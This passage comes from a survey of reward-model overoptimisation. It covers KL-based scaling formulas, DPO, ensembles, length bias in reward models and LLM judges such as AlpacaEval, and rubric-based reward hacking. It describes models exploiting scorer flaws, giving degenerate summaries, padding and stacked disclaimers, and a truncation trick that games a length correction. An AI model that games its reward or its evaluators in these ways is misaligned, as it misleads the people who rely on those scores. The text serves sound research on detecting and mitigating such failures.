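A reward model that agrees with human raters on ordinary summaries may not agree with them on the unusual ones that optimisation produces. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with an earlier reward model than the one behind their main results. It had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about three quarters as much data as the later model. They used it to train writer models under stronger and weaker KL penalties, and labellers compared the resulting summaries with ones written by the people who wrote the posts.

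Under light optimisation, trained human raters preferred the new summaries more often than before. As optimisation continued, their preference for the summaries fell even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

The most heavily optimised model had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a lazy colleague follow almost the same template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something, three question marks follow, the situation is "negatively effecting" something, and the summary ends with a plea for help. The researchers note that the summaries usually still convey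 the rough gist of the post.

A separate test of the reward models suggests where the pleas came from. The team took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three, while the larger model did so about one time in four. Many Reddit users do ask for advice in their posts, so the smaller model had probably learned to associate such questions with good summaries. It is a plausible guess that the pleas came from the same association, but this test used the final reward models rather than the earlier one.

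The same method worked well at moderate strength. The writer models in the main results had moved only 14 to 18 nats from their starting points. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

The final reward model may also have withstood more optimisation than the earlier one. More than 8,000 of its additional training comparisons were between summaries by writer models optimised against the earlier model, so people had already judged some of the text that exploited that model's errors. The team didn't repeat the reinforcement-learning curve with the final reward models, but tested them with best-of-n, using up to 2,048 candidates, or about 6.6 nats.

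In that best-of-n test, the researchers also selected summaries by their ROUGE score. Human preference peaked after less optimisation than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. The comparison is fair even though the scorers use different scales, because best-of-n uses only their rankings. The result shows that overoptimisation is not limited to neural reward models, and that a scorer that predicts human preferences better can be optimised against further before human preference declines.

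Some of the improvement in the main results came from length. The optimised summaries tended to be near the upper limit of 48 tokens, and longer summaries can cover more of a post. To control for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner of each comparison from the two writers' identities and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set that logarithm to zero to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. Preference for the optimised summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

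The correction assumes that length has the same effect whichever model wrote the summary, which may not be true. Still, it shows that length does not explain most of the gain. The token limit also left little room for padding, whereas chat assistants often have more.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues set out to measure such curves precisely, with their gold scorer in place of people. They set the average score of the unoptimised writer model to zero and measured optimisation by d = √KL. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Their formulas for the gold score are

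best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how quickly optimisation brings a benefit, and β how quickly that benefit declines. Both are fitted to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which often has the same symbol.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where its value is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where its value is βd. The gold score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

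By the shortcut given earlier, the best of 16 is at 1.84 nats, or d = 1.35, and the best of 1,000 is at 5.91 nats, or d = 2.43. Suppose, with invented coefficients, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, or roughly the best of 150 candidates. It is 0.90 for the best of 16, 0.95 for the best of 1,000, and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. Someone who tested only the best of 16 and the best of 1,000 would see a small improvement and miss that the score had already started to fall.

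Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the rest of the curve up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

The coefficients depend on the size of the reward model, which the researchers varied from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using a writer model of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of that size, and β fell as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size and only β fell. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β can move the peak much further out. If α were 0.5, for example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 would move the peak from about 20 nats to about 106.

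More training comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

Two results were less expected. A writer model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had an effect like stopping the training early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

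Their formula also gives an estimate of the value of collecting fresh labels along the way, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra term, βd log k, is the predicted benefit of retraining, so going from one round to four adds 1.39βd. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds because the formula fails at very short distances.

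### What the gold scorer leaves out

One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table summarises the answers that a small reward model selected from increasing numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Selected answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
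| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score doesn't follow the smooth average curve here, and Gao and colleagues use the example to show how noisy single questions are. The gold scorer also wrongly rates the pothole above the sponge, which is the right answer, so the experiment counts the pothole as an improvement where a person would probably have recorded a decline.

An error like this can distort the curve in either direction. Biases that the gold scorer shares with the reward model can hide a decline, while a gold scorer that scores strange text inaccurately may show a decline that readers wouldn't see. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the choice of gold scorer could determine whether a reversal appeared. Gao and colleagues also note that people sometimes pick an answer that only appears to meet their needs, which a gold scorer can't reveal.

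In Stiennon and colleagues' study, people judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be similar in quality when their average reward was the same, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model. Gao and colleagues found much the same with the gold scorer. Human ratings therefore support the general pattern, but the values of α and β, and so the location of the peak, come from the gold scorer alone. The same caution applies to 2026 experiments that use newer gold scorers.

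### An example with quality and padding

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to optimisation pushing text outside the range where the reward model's learned associations hold. Length may correlate with quality among ordinary answers, for instance, but not among extremely long ones. Random noise in the scorer is not enough to make quality fall, as the earlier calculation with normally distributed noise showed.

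A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose drafts vary in quality q and padding p, which are independent standard normal variables. Readers like zero padding best, and a negative value means the draft is too terse. The scorer gives each draft S = q + 0.5p, while readers rate it R = q − p². Among unselected drafts, the scorer appears reasonably accurate, with a correlation of 0.52 between its scores and the readers' ratings.

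Now consider only the drafts with a particular score S. The variance of S is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. By the standard rule for normal variables, average quality among these drafts is S/1.25 = 0.8S and average padding is 0.5S/1.25 = 0.4S. Padding still varies around that average, with variance 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8, so the average of p² is 0.8 + 0.16S². Therefore

**E[R|S] = 0.8S − 0.8 − 0.16S².**

The slope is 0.8 − 0.32S, so readers' average rating peaks at S = 2.5.

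| Score S | Average quality | Average padding | Readers' rating, cost p² | Readers' rating, cost p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.80 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.16 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −0.80 | 2.0 |

In this example, quality keeps rising as the score rises. Drafts that score 5 have twice the quality of those that score 2.5, but readers rate them lower because the damage from padding grows faster than the quality. With best-of-n selection, the readers' average rating rises from −1 for a random draft to about 0.10 for the best of 16 and 0.15 for the best of 100, then falls to just below zero for the best of 1,000.

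The last column uses a linear penalty for padding, R = q − p, so the readers' average is 0.8S − 0.4S = 0.4S. The gap between score and rating is 0.6S, which widens as the score rises, but the rating still rises with every step. If each unit of padding cancelled out more than two units of quality, the rating would fall from the start. A linear penalty can't make the rating rise and then fall. In this model, that requires the penalty to grow faster than the benefit of quality.

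Recent theory connects the example to Gao and colleagues' formula. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse the best possible writer model under a KL penalty of strength λ. This model multiplies the original probability of each draft by exp(S/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For normally distributed scores, the average score rises by exactly √(2 × variance × KL). The variance here is 1.25, so the rise is 1.58d. Substituting this into the example gives a gain for readers of

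1.58d × 0.8 − (1.58d)² × 0.16 ≈ d(1.26 − 0.4d).

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula and peaks at d = 1.58, or 2.5 nats. The best λ is 0.5. Halving it to 0.25 doubles the gain in score but leaves readers no better off than before optimisation.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result that doesn't require scores to be normally distributed, which real scores usually aren't. The readers' gain equals the covariance, among the original model's drafts, between the readers' rating and the rescaled weight exp(S/λ). When λ is large, every draft gets a similar weight, so the scorer's overall agreement with readers matters most. When λ is small, a few top-scoring drafts get nearly all the weight, so the gain depends on how readers rate those drafts. This helps to explain why agreement on ordinary text is a poor guide to the results of strong optimisation.

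### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning against a reward model is expensive and difficult to tune. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) became a popular alternative because it has no separate reward model. It relies on the same fact about the best possible writer model, whose probabilities are proportional to π_old(y|x) exp(s/β), where β is once again the strength of the KL penalty. Solving for the score gives

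s = β log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt.

When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the constant cancels. The Bradley–Terry penalty for a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l then becomes

−log σ(β log[π_new(w)/π_old(w)] − β log[π_new(l)/π_old(l)]).

The training algorithm adjusts the writer model to reduce this penalty directly, so the writer model contains its own implicit scorer.

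Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation occurs even when there is no separate scorer to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. The rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, the largest models usually did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two methods.

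Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm that the curves rise and then fall, but don't show that the logarithmic formula is the right description of them.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to comparisons leaving the writer model too much freedom. Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody rates the third. If the original model gave the first two equal probability, the DPO penalty depends only on their relative probabilities under the new model. It is equally low whether the new model gives them 50% each or splits a tiny probability equally between them and gives the rest to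 the unrated third answer. In a toy training problem with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

Length was one of the features involved, but correcting for it in the training objective only changed the shape of the curve. It didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The implicit scores of smaller models, and of models under strong KL penalties, followed length more closely. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. GPT-4 rated these summaries instead of people, so its biases affect the curves just as a gold scorer's would.

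### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, text that one scores too highly may not be overrated by the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with five reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

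Suppose one reward model gives a bad draft a score of 3 and the other four give it 0, while all five give a good draft 0.5. The bad draft wins if the scores are averaged, 0.6 to 0.5, but loses if only the lowest score counts, 0 to 0.5. It also loses if half the variance is subtracted from the average, because its variance is 1.44 and its score falls to 0.6 − 0.72 = −0.12, while the good draft stays at 0.5. But if all five models give the bad draft a 3, it wins under all three rules.

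Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold scorer of 7 billion parameters. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score did not start to fall when they used the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or the ensemble's average score minus the variance. Averaging alone did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In that setting, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

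In reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed the decline but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score. This result is more favourable to the KL penalty than Gao and colleagues' finding that it merely acts like early stopping.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on real human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. For each task, they trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from five separately pretrained language models. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary Reddit summaries. But when two reward models built on different pretrained models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially under a weak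 KL penalty.

Ensembles built from separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles that shared one pretrained model, and both beat a single reward model. Coste and colleagues had used the shared kind, which takes much less compute to train. Combining scores requires a common zero point, because otherwise the lowest of five scores may just come from the model with the lowest zero point. Bradley–Terry training doesn't supply one, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

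Even the best ensembles didn't eliminate overoptimisation. Summaries became too wordy when the model was trained for quality and too short when it was trained for factual accuracy, and chat answers became formulaic. The researchers measured overall improvement with a larger reward model and a prompted language model, so there is again no curve of human ratings. But they could see these patterns in the output itself, and could see that all the reward models in an ensemble rewarded them.

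Monteiro Paes and colleagues draw the same distinction in their theory. They prove that the results of optimising against an ensemble of reward models approach those of optimising against the true reward as the ensemble grows, provided that the individual models' errors average out to zero. Errors that the models share do not average out, so if the labels or the pretraining lead every model to overrate long answers, adding more models won't remove the bias.

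## Answer length in chat assistants

Chat assistants can write far more than the 48-token summaries in OpenAI's 2020 experiment, and training on preferences usually makes their answers longer. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, or it may only take longer to read. To distinguish these cases, researchers have studied how length in the preference data affects the reward model and, through it, the writer model.

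### From preference data to longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on each of three collections of preferences, then used reinforcement learning to optimise a writer model with 7 billion parameters against each reward model. WebGPT contains people's judgements of answers to general questions. Stack uses pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make the worse one, for example, unhelpful.

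| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |

People in the WebGPT data chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that rose strongly with length. When the writer model produced eight answers to the same question, the scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with the answers' lengths. Training the writer model against those scores then more than doubled the average length of its answers.

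To see how the reward model came to favour long answers, Singhal and colleagues recorded its confidence about each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs its confidence stayed close to zero, so it had learned little from them. Its confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. If the real reasons for people's choices are hard to learn, a reward model may rely heavily on an easy feature, such as length, that is only loosely related to those reasons.

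The effect of optimisation on length depends on what the preferences are about. A reward model trained on comparisons of how harmless answers were gave scores that had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and optimising against it did not make answers longer. A short answer, such as a refusal, is often the harmless one.

### How much of the improvement was length

An average score can rise because answers of every length get better or because the writer model produces more long answers. Singhal and colleagues separated these two effects by grouping answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and comparing scores within each group before and after training.

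Suppose training raises the average score of short answers from 1.0 to 1.1 and that of long answers from 2.0 to 2.1. If the share of long answers also rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 increase, or 14%, is improvement at a fixed length.

In the real experiments, the share of the gain that remained at a fixed length was 2% for WebGPT, 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so there was less to gain from making them longer. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15%, so length still explained most of the gain.

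The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers nothing but length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 156 tokens earns 1, whatever they contain. Simulated raters, which were OpenAI models prompted to imitate human annotators, compared the results with answers from the model before training.

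| Preferred to the starting model's answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Writer trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 questions per collection, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. The reward model, trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, did no better than a simple formula.

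The last row suggests that the simulated raters were not just counting words. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary answer, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Rewarding length must have changed something else about the writing. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

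One sample answer shows how length and accuracy can increase together. The question was which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. Before training, the WebGPT writer model chose paper and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then explained in several sentences why the other mixtures wouldn't work. It also wrongly claimed that a magnetic force between the two metals drives them apart. A reader might prefer the new answer but still wish it had stopped after the first line.

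The researchers tried removing pairs from the training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often, which worked on one of three datasets. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation with length but reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, the new writer model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from the original 203, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard trained model's answers 57% of the time. Optimisation therefore doesn't have to lengthen answers if the reward model can learn something besides length from the preferences.

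People supplied the verdicts in WebGPT and the upvotes in Stack, but nobody asked people to judge the trained models' answers. The experiments therefore show where the rise in score came from, but not whether readers thought the longer answers were better or worse.

### Length in chatbot rankings

LLM judges that rank chatbots can have the same preference. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has each chatbot answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline answer, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

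AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analysed. Its use as a public leaderboard exposed the problem. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that telling the baseline model to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

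Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It uses a logistic regression, in which the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer is

σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term).

The model term represents the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's verdicts on this chatbot depend on length. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one.

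The researchers first estimate each instruction's difficulty from all the chatbots' results, then fit the other coefficients separately for each chatbot, so that adding a chatbot doesn't change the others' results. Finally, they set the length difference to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the probabilities.

For example, suppose a chatbot's model term is −0.4, φ is 0.6, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the judge prefers it with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.46), or 51%. Removing the length term lowers this to σ(−0.4), or 40%. The chatbot appeared slightly better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

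A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting an answer to a few characters whenever it was likely to lose, because the regression would then attribute the loss to shortness. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 answers and raised a win rate of 3.7% to a corrected 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

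Across 38 chatbots, correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though with a p-value of 0.07, the improvement could plausibly be due to chance. The correction more clearly reduced the effect of verbosity. The baseline model's win rate now varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was instructed to be more or less verbose. The win rate of an older GPT-4 with fairly short answers rose from 23.6% to 38.1%, while the largest drops in rank were among open models trained on preferences. The researchers consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers, although nobody measured those models at successive stages of training.

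In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) later compared AlpacaEval with three versions of the Arena ranking and found a smaller gain.

| Chatbot Arena ranking | Uncorrected AlpacaEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| August 2024 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| August 2024, adjusted for length | 0.917 | 0.969 |

The last row uses an Arena ranking that removes the effect of length from the votes. The corrected benchmark matches this ranking better than it matches the unadjusted ranking, as expected if voters also reward length. High agreement with raw votes is therefore an odd goal for a correction meant to remove the effect of length.

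The length-controlled win rate became a popular measure of chatbots and of new training methods. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) still lists AlpacaEval among the major benchmarks that rely on LLM judges, but warns that even with a correction for length, a chatbot can raise its score by formatting its answers differently.

### Padding and completeness

A judge may prefer longer answers because it rewards padding or because those answers cover more. Soumik's audit tests these explanations separately. It uses 50 pairs to test for a preference for padding. In each, one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with elaboration but no new facts. Another 25 pairs test whether the judge detects missing content. In each of these, one answer is complete and the other stops after roughly 40% of the text.

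For the padded pairs, each judge's score is the share in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. All five judges, including the three that favoured padding, chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time.

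The negative score for Claude comes from a difference of six pairs out of 50, so the evidence that it penalises padding is weak. Soumik also assumed, without asking people, that the right verdict on every padded pair was a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, and a judge might favour padding from its own model family over padding written by a person. These judges are now old, but the variation between them is a good reason to test each new one. No prompting method he tried consistently reduced the preference for length across models.

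Some recent reward models have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems with three kinds of answer: a correct one of about 171 words, a correct but wordy one of about 477, and an incorrect one of about 184. A scorer that measures only correctness should score a right answer higher than a wrong one equally often whether the right answer is short or long.

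The oldest of the five models often chose the correct answer when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbosity, did worse when the correct answer was long. They sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one, which few readers would do.

### Translation scorers that mark down long texts

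Programs that score translations can penalise length for a similar reason. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six quality estimators, which score a translation without a human translation for comparison. They joined consecutive passages, each one or two sentences long, from professional translations they considered free of errors. In all ten language pairs, all six estimators scored five joined passages lower than the first passage alone.

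The largest fall was 13.5 points on a 100-point scale, for a judge based on the language model Qwen3-8B. A minor translation error lowers the score by four points on that scale, so the fall was equivalent to more than three minor errors, although the text contained no errors.

A second experiment held the content fixed by having a language model paraphrase translations. Two professional bilingual annotators assessed the resulting pairs without labels showing which version was shorter, and the researchers kept the 1,759 pairs that both judged equal in quality. Estimators trained on human ratings tended to favour the shorter version. One of them, CometKiwi, chose it 60.4% of the time for translations into English but only 50.4% for translations out of English. Two small LLM judges were close to neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the shorter version only 42.2% of the time for translations into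 English and 40.6% for translations out of English.

That last result agrees well with Soumik's audit, which used a different kind of text. His score of +0.24 for the same model means that it favoured the shorter answer 38% of the time, if ties count as half.

Zhang and colleagues traced the penalty in one estimator, MetricX-24, to its training data, which contained few long texts without errors. The estimator learned that longer translations tend to contain more errors, and it applied this association even to texts where it was false. Larger versions were no better, but training the estimator to predict errors per unit of length instead of the total reduced the penalty. Chat reward models made a similar mistake when they learned that longer answers tend to win and applied that to answers where it was false.

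### Rubrics made of things to include

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubrics can encourage padding, even though they list specific things a good answer should do. For each question, an LLM judge decides which items on a checklist an answer satisfies, and the reward is the share of the total weight carried by those items.

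In the medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6% was for avoiding faults. If a rubric had ten equally weighted items, nine about inclusion and one about accuracy, a new paragraph that covered two more topics but introduced an error would gain 0.2 and lose 0.1, so the reward would rise. A paragraph that added nothing would not lower the reward.

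During training on medical questions with a strong judge, the average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that required including something, but fell slightly for those that required avoiding a fault. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the trained writer model with the original. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

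| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for the second comparison may have exaggerated the contrast. The judges had to count false claims and mark an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The correctness scale also depends on the number of errors, not their rate. Answers that satisfied more inclusion items tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was unchanged. The trained model may therefore have been about as reliable per sentence as before, and lost marks because it wrote more sentences. The extra errors may still leave a patient who has to act on the answer worse off.

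Answers grew less on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, where they became 1.7 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between inclusion items and length only a correlation, since they didn't train a model with the weights changed. They also didn't have people compare answers from before and after training.

One response is to add conciseness to the scoring guide. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a necessity scale that gives an answer full marks only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it.

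### When a longer answer is better

Longer answers are often better, and people often prefer them. The truncated answers in Soumik's audit left out useful content, which any sensible scorer should penalise. A correction that removes all effect of length would also remove some legitimate credit for completeness. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the goal is to compare chatbots as if their answers were equally long.

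Holding content fixed makes the question clearer, but each method has a limitation. Grouping answers by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, uses natural text but can't show whether the longer answers deserved their higher scores. Artificial padding separates length from content but may produce text that nobody would write. The maths problems have verifiable answers, but most requests to a chat assistant don't. Zhang and colleagues' paraphrases come closest to a fair test, because trained raters confirmed that both versions were equally good. The preferences in that test were mostly modest. The next section extends the comparison to human preferences about chat answers, using a matched-pair test of five features.

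The benefit of length also seems to depend on whether the extra words work through a problem or just elaborate. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the company DatologyAI compared small models that answer questions about images. General wordiness did not improve accuracy in any of eight groups of tasks. Step-by-step reasoning did better than concise answers in four groups for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one for models with 4 billion. The company was promoting its own method for making models concise, and accuracy is only part of what a reader wants from an explanation.

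### Correcting the score after training

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for each character, but the right amount depends on the scale of the model's scores. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the usual score at each length and subtract that.

Suppose answers of about 1,000 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of about 2,000 characters score 3.0. A short answer that scores 2.6 is then 0.6 above the average for its length, while a long one that scores 3.2 is only 0.2 above. The short answer therefore ranks higher after the correction, despite its lower raw score. The researchers estimate the averages smoothly with a local regression that gives more weight to answers of similar length.

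They tested this on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy rose by 3.11 percentage points on average, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty, and the worst result was a loss of about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

The researchers also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. The table shows the results with one reward model, FsfairX, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates and lengths in characters.

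| | Llama 3 8B: length | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Gemma 2 9B: length | Gemma 2 9B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,967 | 23.9% | 1,521 | 47.0% |
| Original score | 2,404 | 41.8% | 2,365 | 62.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 1,989 | 50.0% | 1,491 | 67.5% |
| Local correction | 1,867 | 51.4% | 1,798 | 69.5% |

Most of the benefit came from correcting for length at all, since the fixed penalty did nearly as well as the local method. Models trained on the corrected scores also declined less on eight other benchmarks than models trained on the original scores. But the win rate is based on GPT-4's judgments and has its own adjustment for length, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the shorter answers.

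The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, which the objection in the previous section calls into question. If the long answers in the sample are better, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve. Huang and colleagues offer an adjustable constant for removing only part of the estimated effect of length, but somebody has to decide how much of that effect readers would endorse.

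Fein and colleagues correct the model's internal calculations instead. They average the activations, the numbers inside the reward model, for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers. The difference between the averages gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then replace the activations h for a new answer with

h − (p · h)p,

where p has length 1. This removes the part of h that lies along p before the model calculates a score. Because both sets of answers are correct, the direction is less likely to include correctness itself. The method reduced the preference for long answers in the old reward model and the penalty on them in the newer ones, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark.

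Scorers can also reward features other than length. Huang and colleagues gained 1.86 points on RewardBench when they corrected for headings, lists and bold type instead of length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. Since such features often occur together, correcting for length alone may redirect the optimisation to another of them, as Lamparth and colleagues argue.

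## Vagueness, hedging and confident wording

Two answers of the same length can differ in how much they claim and how firmly. If someone asks when a bridge opened, "It opened in 1932" is a direct answer, and "I think it opened in 1932" is a hedged one. "It opened at an important time for the city and has shaped transport, trade and tourism" is vague. "I can't say" is a refusal to take a position, which researchers call abstention.

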